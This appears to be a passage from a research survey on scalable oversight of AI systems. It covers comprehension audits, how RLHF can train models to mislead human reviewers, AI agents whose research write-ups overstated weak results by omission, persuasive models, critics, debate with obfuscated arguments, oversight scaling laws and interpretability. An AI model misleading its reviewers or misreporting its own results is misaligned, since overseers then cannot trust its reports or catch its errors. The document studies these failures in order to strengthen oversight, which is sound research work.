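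Tests in software inspection showed the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the estimate of remaining faults comes out too low (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*). A correction based on experience improved the estimate. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial (*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*). That finding counts against relying on two reviewers, as in the example.

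The same group's later study, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, recommended a version that allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. It uses a formula called the jackknife, which treats flaws that only one reviewer found as a sign that more remain. With two reviewers, the simplest jackknife adds half the number of such flaws to the total found. In the example with 50 flaws, it gives 33 + 8 = 41, better than 37 but still too low. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favored this version, but that the field needed more experience using the method in practice.

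If a capture-recapture estimate is well above the number of flaws found, the team should probably review the work again, but a low estimate doesn't show that the work is clean. The method also needs plenty of flaws. If an explanation has a single fatal flaw and every reviewer misses it, the team has no findings to compare.

### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, meetings in which staff explain AI-written research to independent auditors. The audits would test how well the people who directed the work and accepted its results understand it, instead of counting flaws. The auditors would study the work first, then call the meeting at short notice so that staff had little time to cram. Staff could use AI tools only to find and display their work. How much they would have to understand depends on the subject.

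| Understanding required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Thorough | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team did the work |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than is usual in the industry | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

At least one member of the team would need an adequate answer on each important point, but no one would have to know everything. The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure would pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team had fixed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals would not face discipline, which should give them less reason to bluff.

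Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term Cognitive Integrity Threshold for the minimum a person must understand to provide meaningful oversight. To meet it, a person must be able to find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. They suggest tests taken without AI help, such as diagnosing planted bugs and reviewing medical charts with planted errors. They don't give a passing score, so each organisation would have to set its own.

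They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly below the threshold instead of declining gradually, but they report no experiment that tests this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. That looks gradual, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and participants rated their own skill.

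Some software projects already have a rule of this kind. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, requires contributors to answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) points out that this is stricter than the European Union's AI Act, which requires overseers to be able to understand a high-risk system but not to demonstrate that they do. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 open-source policies on AI require human oversight of contributions, on the grounds that contributors should understand their code and be able to explain it.

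No study has yet shown that comprehension audits or the minimum threshold reduce missed flaws. They plausibly would, but someone who can explain the design of a shop's software may still overlook an error in its discount rule. A company could test this by planting errors in the work of teams that pass an audit and teams that fail, then comparing how often each group catches them. Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot that would instead measure cost, feasibility and how often auditors agree. They acknowledge that finding few gaps could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit was too weak to expose what they didn't understand.

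Oral examinations may also reward people who speak well. Auditors are supposed to make allowances for nerves, disability and language, and to ask follow-up questions that expose rehearsed answers. The pilot aims for 90% agreement between auditors, but two auditors could agree because the same confident speaker impressed them both.

The pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If only one in a thousand would fail, the chance is about 2%. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing work that looks risky, but they would probably still miss a rare failure in work that looks routine.

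## What changes when an explanation is trained to convince?

The detection rates so far come mostly from flaws that people made by accident or researchers planted. Explanations from AI systems may contain a different mix of flaws, because developers often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. If raters overlook some kinds of flaw, this training doesn't remove them and can make them more common. In the first experiment to measure this effect directly, reviewers missed many more errors after the model was trained this way. Problems with the experiment's design make it hard to say how typical that result is.

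### Selecting for flaws that people miss

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 500 right and the other 500 wrong because they are too hard for it. At first, 60% of the wrong answers contain an obvious flaw, which a reviewer catches 80% of the time. The other 40% contain a subtle flaw, which the reviewer catches 20% of the time. The reviewer approves 90% of the correct answers.

In each round of training, the developer keeps the approved answers and trains the model to write more like them. The reviewer approves 80% of answers with subtle flaws and 20% of answers with obvious ones, so the ratio of subtle to obvious flaws quadruples every round.

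| | Answers that are correct | Answers approved | Wrong answers with a subtle flaw | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 67% | 40% | 56% |
| After one round | 50% | 77% | 73% | 36% |
| After two rounds | 50% | 82% | 91% | 25% |
| After three rounds | 50% | 84% | 98% | 21% |

The reviewer still spots each kind of flaw as well as before. The share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 33% to 47%, but a developer who looks only at approvals would think the model had improved a lot. If one step in a hundred is flawed, a detection rate of 21% would also cut the earlier estimate's 26-step limit to about 13 steps.

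Testing reviewers with planted errors might not reveal the change. If a team planted the same errors before and after training, its reviewers would score the same both times, because training changed only the model's own errors.

The example assumes that the model can't learn to answer the hard questions, so correctness stays flat. If the model could learn to answer them, training on approval would also push it toward correct answers, since the reviewer approves those most often. So the problem should be worst on tasks that the model can't yet do.

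*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same argument to AI-written safety research. It argues that the errors left after training are likely to resemble those people miss, so this research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human work. This is a prediction, and the argument alone doesn't establish how large the effect is.

### The first direct measurement

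Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers with experience of this kind of reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

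The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and once on ratings of arguments about similar passages. The programming task had too few human ratings to learn from, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They used two because reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

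| | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The detection rate fell from about 70% to 52% for wrong programs, and to about a third for wrong reading answers. These rates slightly overstate detection, because the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

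Reviewers tried just as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models got more answers right, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, caused the rise.

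The reading results have a serious weakness, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that supplied the ratings did not receive the passages. When the researchers repeated the general-preferences version with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

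Wen and colleagues argue in reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that human raters with limited time wouldn't check a long passage. Their reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*.

The critics are probably right that the reading experiment is a poor model of how leading companies train their systems. It is closer to the example with 500 impossible questions, where a model can't find the right answer and the rater can't tell. The experiment is still relevant because scalable oversight has to deal with such cases. The critics also didn't repeat the programming experiment, where the code had cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

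They also did not repeat the part with human reviewers. Their retrained model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has checked whether people would find those errors harder to notice than the ones it made before training. The original experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with human reviewers and a current model.

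*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the closest later result. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. The study measured the language itself, so it doesn't show how many errors the evaluators missed.

### Persuasive models and overstated results

The evidence that current models are persuasive is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In text conversations about British policy, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In a test with real money, AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers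 did.

This is only indirect evidence about checking. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so someone who changes their mind hasn't necessarily missed an error. The participants also weren't looking for flaws or paid for finding them. Most of the change in opinion had faded when researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, but that is less reassuring for oversight, because an approval usually takes effect immediately.

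People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Knowing more about the issue reduced AI's advantage over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points to 5.4.

The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Limiting the length of an explanation might therefore protect reviewers and give them less to read. But nobody has tested this on reviewers, and a short explanation can leave out the step that contains the flaw.

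*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people can check an explanation, because its questions had correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, both now old models, were better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards wrong answers. Only Claude was also better at steering them towards right ones. The researchers assigned the models these goals, so the result shows what models can do when asked and is only weak evidence of what training for approval produces.

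Models can also give a misleading impression of their own work without anyone asking them to. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to invent a new training method. The target was a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains and Fable's achieved no real improvement, but both models' write-ups implied success.

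Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence might therefore have approved them. The problem was mostly what they left out, and omissions are also among the hardest errors to catch in spreadsheets and research papers.

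Epoch's researchers found the problems by checking each result and reading the records of what the models had done. We can't tell from this experiment whether training on human approval caused the overstatement.

### Training models to be checkable

If training can make errors harder to notice, it may also be able to do the opposite. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

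OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training a model with rewards only for correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they had on the original model's solutions. Rewarding correctness rather than persuasiveness can therefore still make solutions harder to check, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow them.

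Their alternative is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. It works like this:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and some of the solutions are wrong.
2. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
3. The prover then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
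4. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the training data for the next verifier, and the cycle repeats.

Each new verifier is trained on the errors that fooled the last one, which is possible because the right answers are already known. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the model is rewarded for errors that raters miss.

Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's, and it solved many more problems than the original model. A problem about ages shows how the solutions changed. The original model gave a girl's age as 3² = 9, which is correct but doesn't show where the number came from. After five rounds, the model first stated that another girl was 3 and that this one was three times as old, and then multiplied.

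The helpful prover improved only about half as much as it did when trained on correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid this by leaving the problem-solving model alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. A reader could then check the translation without learning how the first model found the answer, much as a Lean proof can support a theorem without following the published argument.

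Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction. A legible solution lets someone check whether the answer is right, whatever reasoning the model used. That is enough for a mathematics problem but not for the bleach refusal, where a clear explanation could still misrepresent the model's reasoning.

The results also leave some doubt about how well the game protects people. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, although the researchers say this came from a pilot study with possible design flaws. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable.

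The game's biggest limitation is that it needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained this way on many subjects would also write checkable solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, but they tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

### Time, expertise and tools

Much of the gap between convincing and correct in these experiments may come from the time limits. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the reference answers came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit, so people could evidently have caught the errors that reviewers missed in three minutes if they had had longer. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had even less time. Neither study tested how much the gap would shrink if reviewers had an hour.

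Expertise probably helps less than people would hope. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They might have done worse against errors that remained after a model was trained to win approval. *Plausibility as Failure* found that evaluators relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can increase without the content becoming more accurate. Neither study compared experts with beginners.

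Tools can help much more when they check the work directly. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. A reviewer with the full set could have caught every wrong program in seconds. A proof checker is also unaffected by how convincing a proof sounds, though someone still has to read the theorem's statement. AI critics and debate may help where no such check exists.

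A tool that detects planted flaws may still miss flaws that training has selected. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a wrong answer. In earlier research, this kind of probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly when the model was deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance.

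Teams can check for this problem by rechecking a random sample of approved explanations, with no time limit and with methods not used in training. In the example with 1,000 questions, the share of approved answers that were wrong rose from 33% to 47%. A team would need to recheck about 200 approved answers from before training and 200 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large. At an hour each, that would take 400 hours.

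## Do AI critics, debate and decomposition extend the limit?

Rechecking approved work by hand takes so long that researchers have tried giving AI part of the job. The main methods are splitting a hard judgement into small ones (decomposition), having an AI point out suspected flaws (critics), and having two AIs argue while a person decides which is right (debate). All three can greatly reduce how much a person has to read, but in trials people's accuracy has usually improved only modestly. The person also has to rely on someone else to divide the question sensibly, mention the important flaws or attack the weakest step.

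### Splitting a judgement into pieces

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an early test of decomposition in which people judged claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations. If the judges found any step weak, the whole argument failed.

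People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the argument split into steps and the ratings combined by the best rule, judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought had picked that rule after seeing the results. Under another rule, judges rejected about two thirds of the false claims and half of the true ones. The arguments averaged only about four steps, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

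Some of the mistakes show why certain judgements are hard to split into parts. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only the quotations could easily assume they were teenagers. Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but these clues were too scattered to fit in a short quotation.

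Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the difference, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. As in the earlier puzzle about who played which sport where, the main claim depended on a connection that the separate pieces did not contain.

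AI can now decompose questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small model, divide difficult questions into about nine subtasks each. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, gave people the rest (about a fifth) and combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from at most about 30 questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

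Decomposition failed on some questions that asked people to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and never made the AI's behaviour a subtask, so people could answer every subtask correctly and still miss the deception. Someone therefore still has to check that the subtasks cover the original question, which requires some understanding of the whole.

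Splitting a question into simpler subquestions may do more for faithfulness. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023), a model answered the subquestions in separate contexts. Its written reasoning was much more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the model lost some of the accuracy that step-by-step reasoning adds.

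### Critics that point out flaws

Suppose a program should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", and the code checks whether a file's path starts with "/safedir". A file in "/safedir2" would pass the check. Many reviewers would miss this flaw, but anyone who reads a comment pointing it out can confirm it in seconds.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in short programs, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python, took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, even though the researchers had asked for bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

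On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time. Assisted reviewers invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than reviewers working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

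A person can check the flaws that an AI critic reports, but not the ones it leaves out. When McAleese and colleagues let critics write longer reviews, the critics caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The number of comments can also be a burden, as with the 512 that GPT-5.5 made on ten psychology papers.

CriticGPT also had limits. In another experiment, an early critic did not significantly help contractors decide, in 20 minutes, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also says that the research covered errors a critic can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across an answer. So the research didn't test critics on the flaws people find hardest, which have many interacting parts.

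Later trials suggest that people benefit more from an AI's evidence than from its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker did better overall, but people did better on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. The table shows how accurately people judged those sentences with different kinds of help.

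| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict for most sentences and the majority vote of people who saw the quotations for the uncertain ones. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

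In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice and did better unaided, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A team that adopts an AI assistant should therefore periodically remeasure its reviewers' accuracy with and without the assistant.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had got right and by 5 points, which could be chance, on questions it had got wrong. People working alone were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Always choosing correctly between the person and the model would have raised accuracy from the model's 69% to about 78%, but choosing by confidence added only 0.4 points. The participants were not experts, and experts might have added more.

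### Checking only the disputed step

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge questions too complex for them to answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large code change. One AI writes the change and another looks for flaws. The second AI says a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function to show that it doesn't, and the second replies that one step of the trace misdescribes a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second says the company uses a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company uses.

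Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, arranged as ten main claims that each rest on ten smaller ones, and so on. The opponent picks one claim to dispute at each level, so after four rounds only one step remains. The judge has seen about 40 claims and has to check one of them. A person checking all 10,000 steps would almost certainly miss some flaws, even with a high detection rate.

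Debate works only if the opponent can find a flaw and has a reason to point it out. If both AIs overlook the flaw or cooperate to hide it, the judge will check a sound step and approve a false argument.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often exploit this. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

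Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime. The honest debater knows that it isn't, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater splits the claim into ten smaller claims, that the number has no factor in the first range, none in the second, and so on. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that may be practically impossible. If only one range contains a factor, a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. After four rounds of splitting, the chance of guessing right every time is one in 10,000.

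The judge could run the quick test here, but most subjects have no such test. In those subjects, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who insists that it has a flaw but can't find it. A dishonest opponent of a sound argument would look the same. A judge who always sides with the argument will therefore accept obfuscated ones, but always siding with the opponent would mean rejecting sound ones.

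### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which removes the need to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

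In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. On average, one of the ten would then be false, which is enough to cast doubt on the main claim. The prover can object that a particular range deserves more than 90%, but this is like betting at fair odds. It gains nothing on average unless it has some idea where the factor is, so the estimator wins if neither side can locate the flaw.

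Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this without much more computation than the prover uses. Their result assumes that people judge the smallest questions correctly, that the problem splits into such questions, and that training brings both AIs close to their best strategies.

A sound argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. If an argument needs 100 independent subclaims to all be true, and the estimator gives each one a 99% probability, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The prover may be unable to show that any single estimate is too low, so it would lose even if the argument were sound. Arguments with overlapping support are more stable. For example, the case that a program works doesn't depend on any one test if the program has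 many.

Without stability, the method rejects some sound arguments, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones. Rejecting sound arguments is safer than accepting false ones, although the method may reject long proofs in which every step is essential. A proof checker is a better tool for those proofs.

The paper is an example of how hard proofs are to check. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors.

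### Trials with human judges

In most debate trials, people choose between two answers, so guessing gives 50%. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. This is a weak baseline because the AI deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time, and it can get weaker as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Comparing judges' answers before and after a debate is more useful.

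In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters.

| Subject | Type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
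|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both trials, but judges were still wrong about 30% of the time in one and 42% in the other. Carro and colleagues found a 16-point gain, but they had deliberately given about half of their judges a false belief about the subject, and the debate group began below chance. Part of the gain could therefore have come from judges abandoning their beliefs and guessing, which would have brought them to 50%. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so confidence was informative but far from a guarantee of a correct answer.

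Combining several judges' votes helped more. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not significantly improve accuracy further.

The AI's accuracy without debate is another important baseline. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right answer about 85% of the time on its own. The comparison is unfair to the human judges because the researchers chose many of them for their false beliefs. Still, someone who trusted the model would do better to ask it directly. Debate is meant for overseers who can't trust the model, and a trial tests that situation imperfectly if the AI has no reason to mislead anyone except when instructed to.

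Other results are mixed. In 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* reported no benefit for people who could see only part of a passage. Jain and colleagues found that showing people two opposing AI arguments was no better than giving them no help, and worse than giving them quotations. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier trials and concluded that debate helps more when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. A debater can then quote the relevant sentence, which gives the judge something definite to check.

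Carro and colleagues also did not train their debaters against these judges. Training debaters to win could make them better at exposing false claims or at exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and Carro and colleagues cite evidence of both. In one experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, training through debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback.

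### What happens as the gap grows

Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to predict how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9%. In their model, skill at a particular oversight game rises with general ability, but only between two plateaus. Below the lower one an AI can't do the task at all, and above the upper one extra ability makes no difference. If 100 points of general ability add only 20 points of skill at a game between the plateaus, a general gap of 400 points shrinks to 80 in that game, and the weaker player's expected score rises to about 39%.

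They also modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps make each stage more likely to succeed, but they also add stages. Four stages that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 66% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
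|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about spotting liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. These numbers are much more precise than the evidence for real oversight. They come from games between AI systems under rules the researchers chose, and giving the overseer more time or information could change them. Every game also has a definite winner, whereas an overseer who approves a flawed explanation may never discover the mistake. The general pattern is plausible, but the figures don't measure how often a person would succeed.

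### Impossible judgements and expensive ones

Scalable oversight could be meant to solve either of two problems. An AI might do things too subtle for anyone to judge, however long they studied them. Or it might do thousands of things that a person could judge in a day or a week each, when the overseer has only a few minutes for each one. In the second case, AI help only has to reduce the time a person needs to make a good judgement.

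The evidence in earlier sections mostly fits the second problem. Given enough time, people could answer the reading questions that reviewers failed to answer in three minutes, and referees found the gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People can work out even five-way interactions by subtracting step by step.

But this evidence could hardly have supported the first problem, because researchers can measure detection rates only on tasks that somebody can already judge. Tasks that nobody can judge may exist, but experiments like these would not include them.

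If the problem is mainly how long verification takes, overseers have to decide how to divide their time. With 40 hours, a team could judge 1,000 outputs for 2.4 minutes each or 40 outputs for an hour each. Longer reviews are better for a few high-stakes decisions. For training, the better choice depends on how much a model learns from each careful judgement, which may change as models grow. Speed also matters because an AI agent may have to wait for approval before it can continue.

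### Who checks the assistants?

Transluce, a research lab, is trying to make oversight less work by training AI assistants specifically for it. It chooses tasks where finding something is hard but confirming it is comparatively easy. For example, one assistant searches for realistic prompts that lead a model to encourage self-harm. The number of possible prompts is enormous, but once the assistant has found one that works, a person can see the problem by reading the model's reply. Another AI can also score the reply, so the lab can train the assistant on far more examples than people could check.

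Specialised assistants might not need to be as capable as the models they oversee. In one test, a small specialised model was better than GPT-4 at describing what activates individual parts of a network. The ratings that Engels and colleagues use tie skill at oversight to general ability, so they may be too pessimistic if this result holds for other tasks.

These assistants have the same weakness as critics. A person can confirm a harmful reply that the assistant finds, but if it finds none, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor. The AI that scores the assistant during training can also make mistakes, and the assistant may learn to exploit them.

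Using the assistant to train the overseen model could also teach the model to avoid only the bad behaviour that the assistant detects, just as training on human approval can favour errors that people miss. Developers can reduce this risk by using the assistant only for audits after training, but then they can't use it to correct the model during training.

Transluce proposes testing an assistant by whether people who use it can accurately answer questions about the model it oversees. This is a test of simulatability, and it needs questions with known answers. A team could create some by training a model to have a hidden bad habit, and then compare how often people find the habit with and without the assistant.

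## What can a safety argument based on interpretability claim?

AI assistants can help people find bad behaviour in a model, but a safety case has to give reasons to think the bad behaviour is absent. Interpretability researchers can sometimes explain how a model arrived at a particular word, and an overseer can check much of that explanation. But interpretability alone can't yet support the claim that a large model contains no dangerous mechanism, because that claim covers every part of the model, including the parts nobody has examined.

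### How researchers make an attribution graph

The explanation of the bleach refusal came from an attribution graph, which maps the features behind a single word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they make one:

1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that are easier to interpret. Of the 30 million features in the substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 are active on a typical word or word fragment.
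2. They run a prompt through the original model and hold its attention patterns fixed. Wherever the substitute's activity differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word.
4. They prune the graph by deleting the nodes and connections that had the least influence on that word.
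5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

With the error nodes added, the graph always matches the model's output, but part of the match comes from these nodes, which explain nothing. In a smaller research model, the substitute without error nodes chose the same next word as the original only half the time, on a test that left out easy words.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections before pruning. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections, which is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

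According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Only about a quarter of attempts succeed, so if each attempt takes three hours, one good explanation takes about 12 hours, and 1,000 would take one person about six years. Better tools should reduce this time. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a researcher who spent several days annotating printed activations by hand before developing a method that compares how features respond to related prompts.

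### What pruning leaves out

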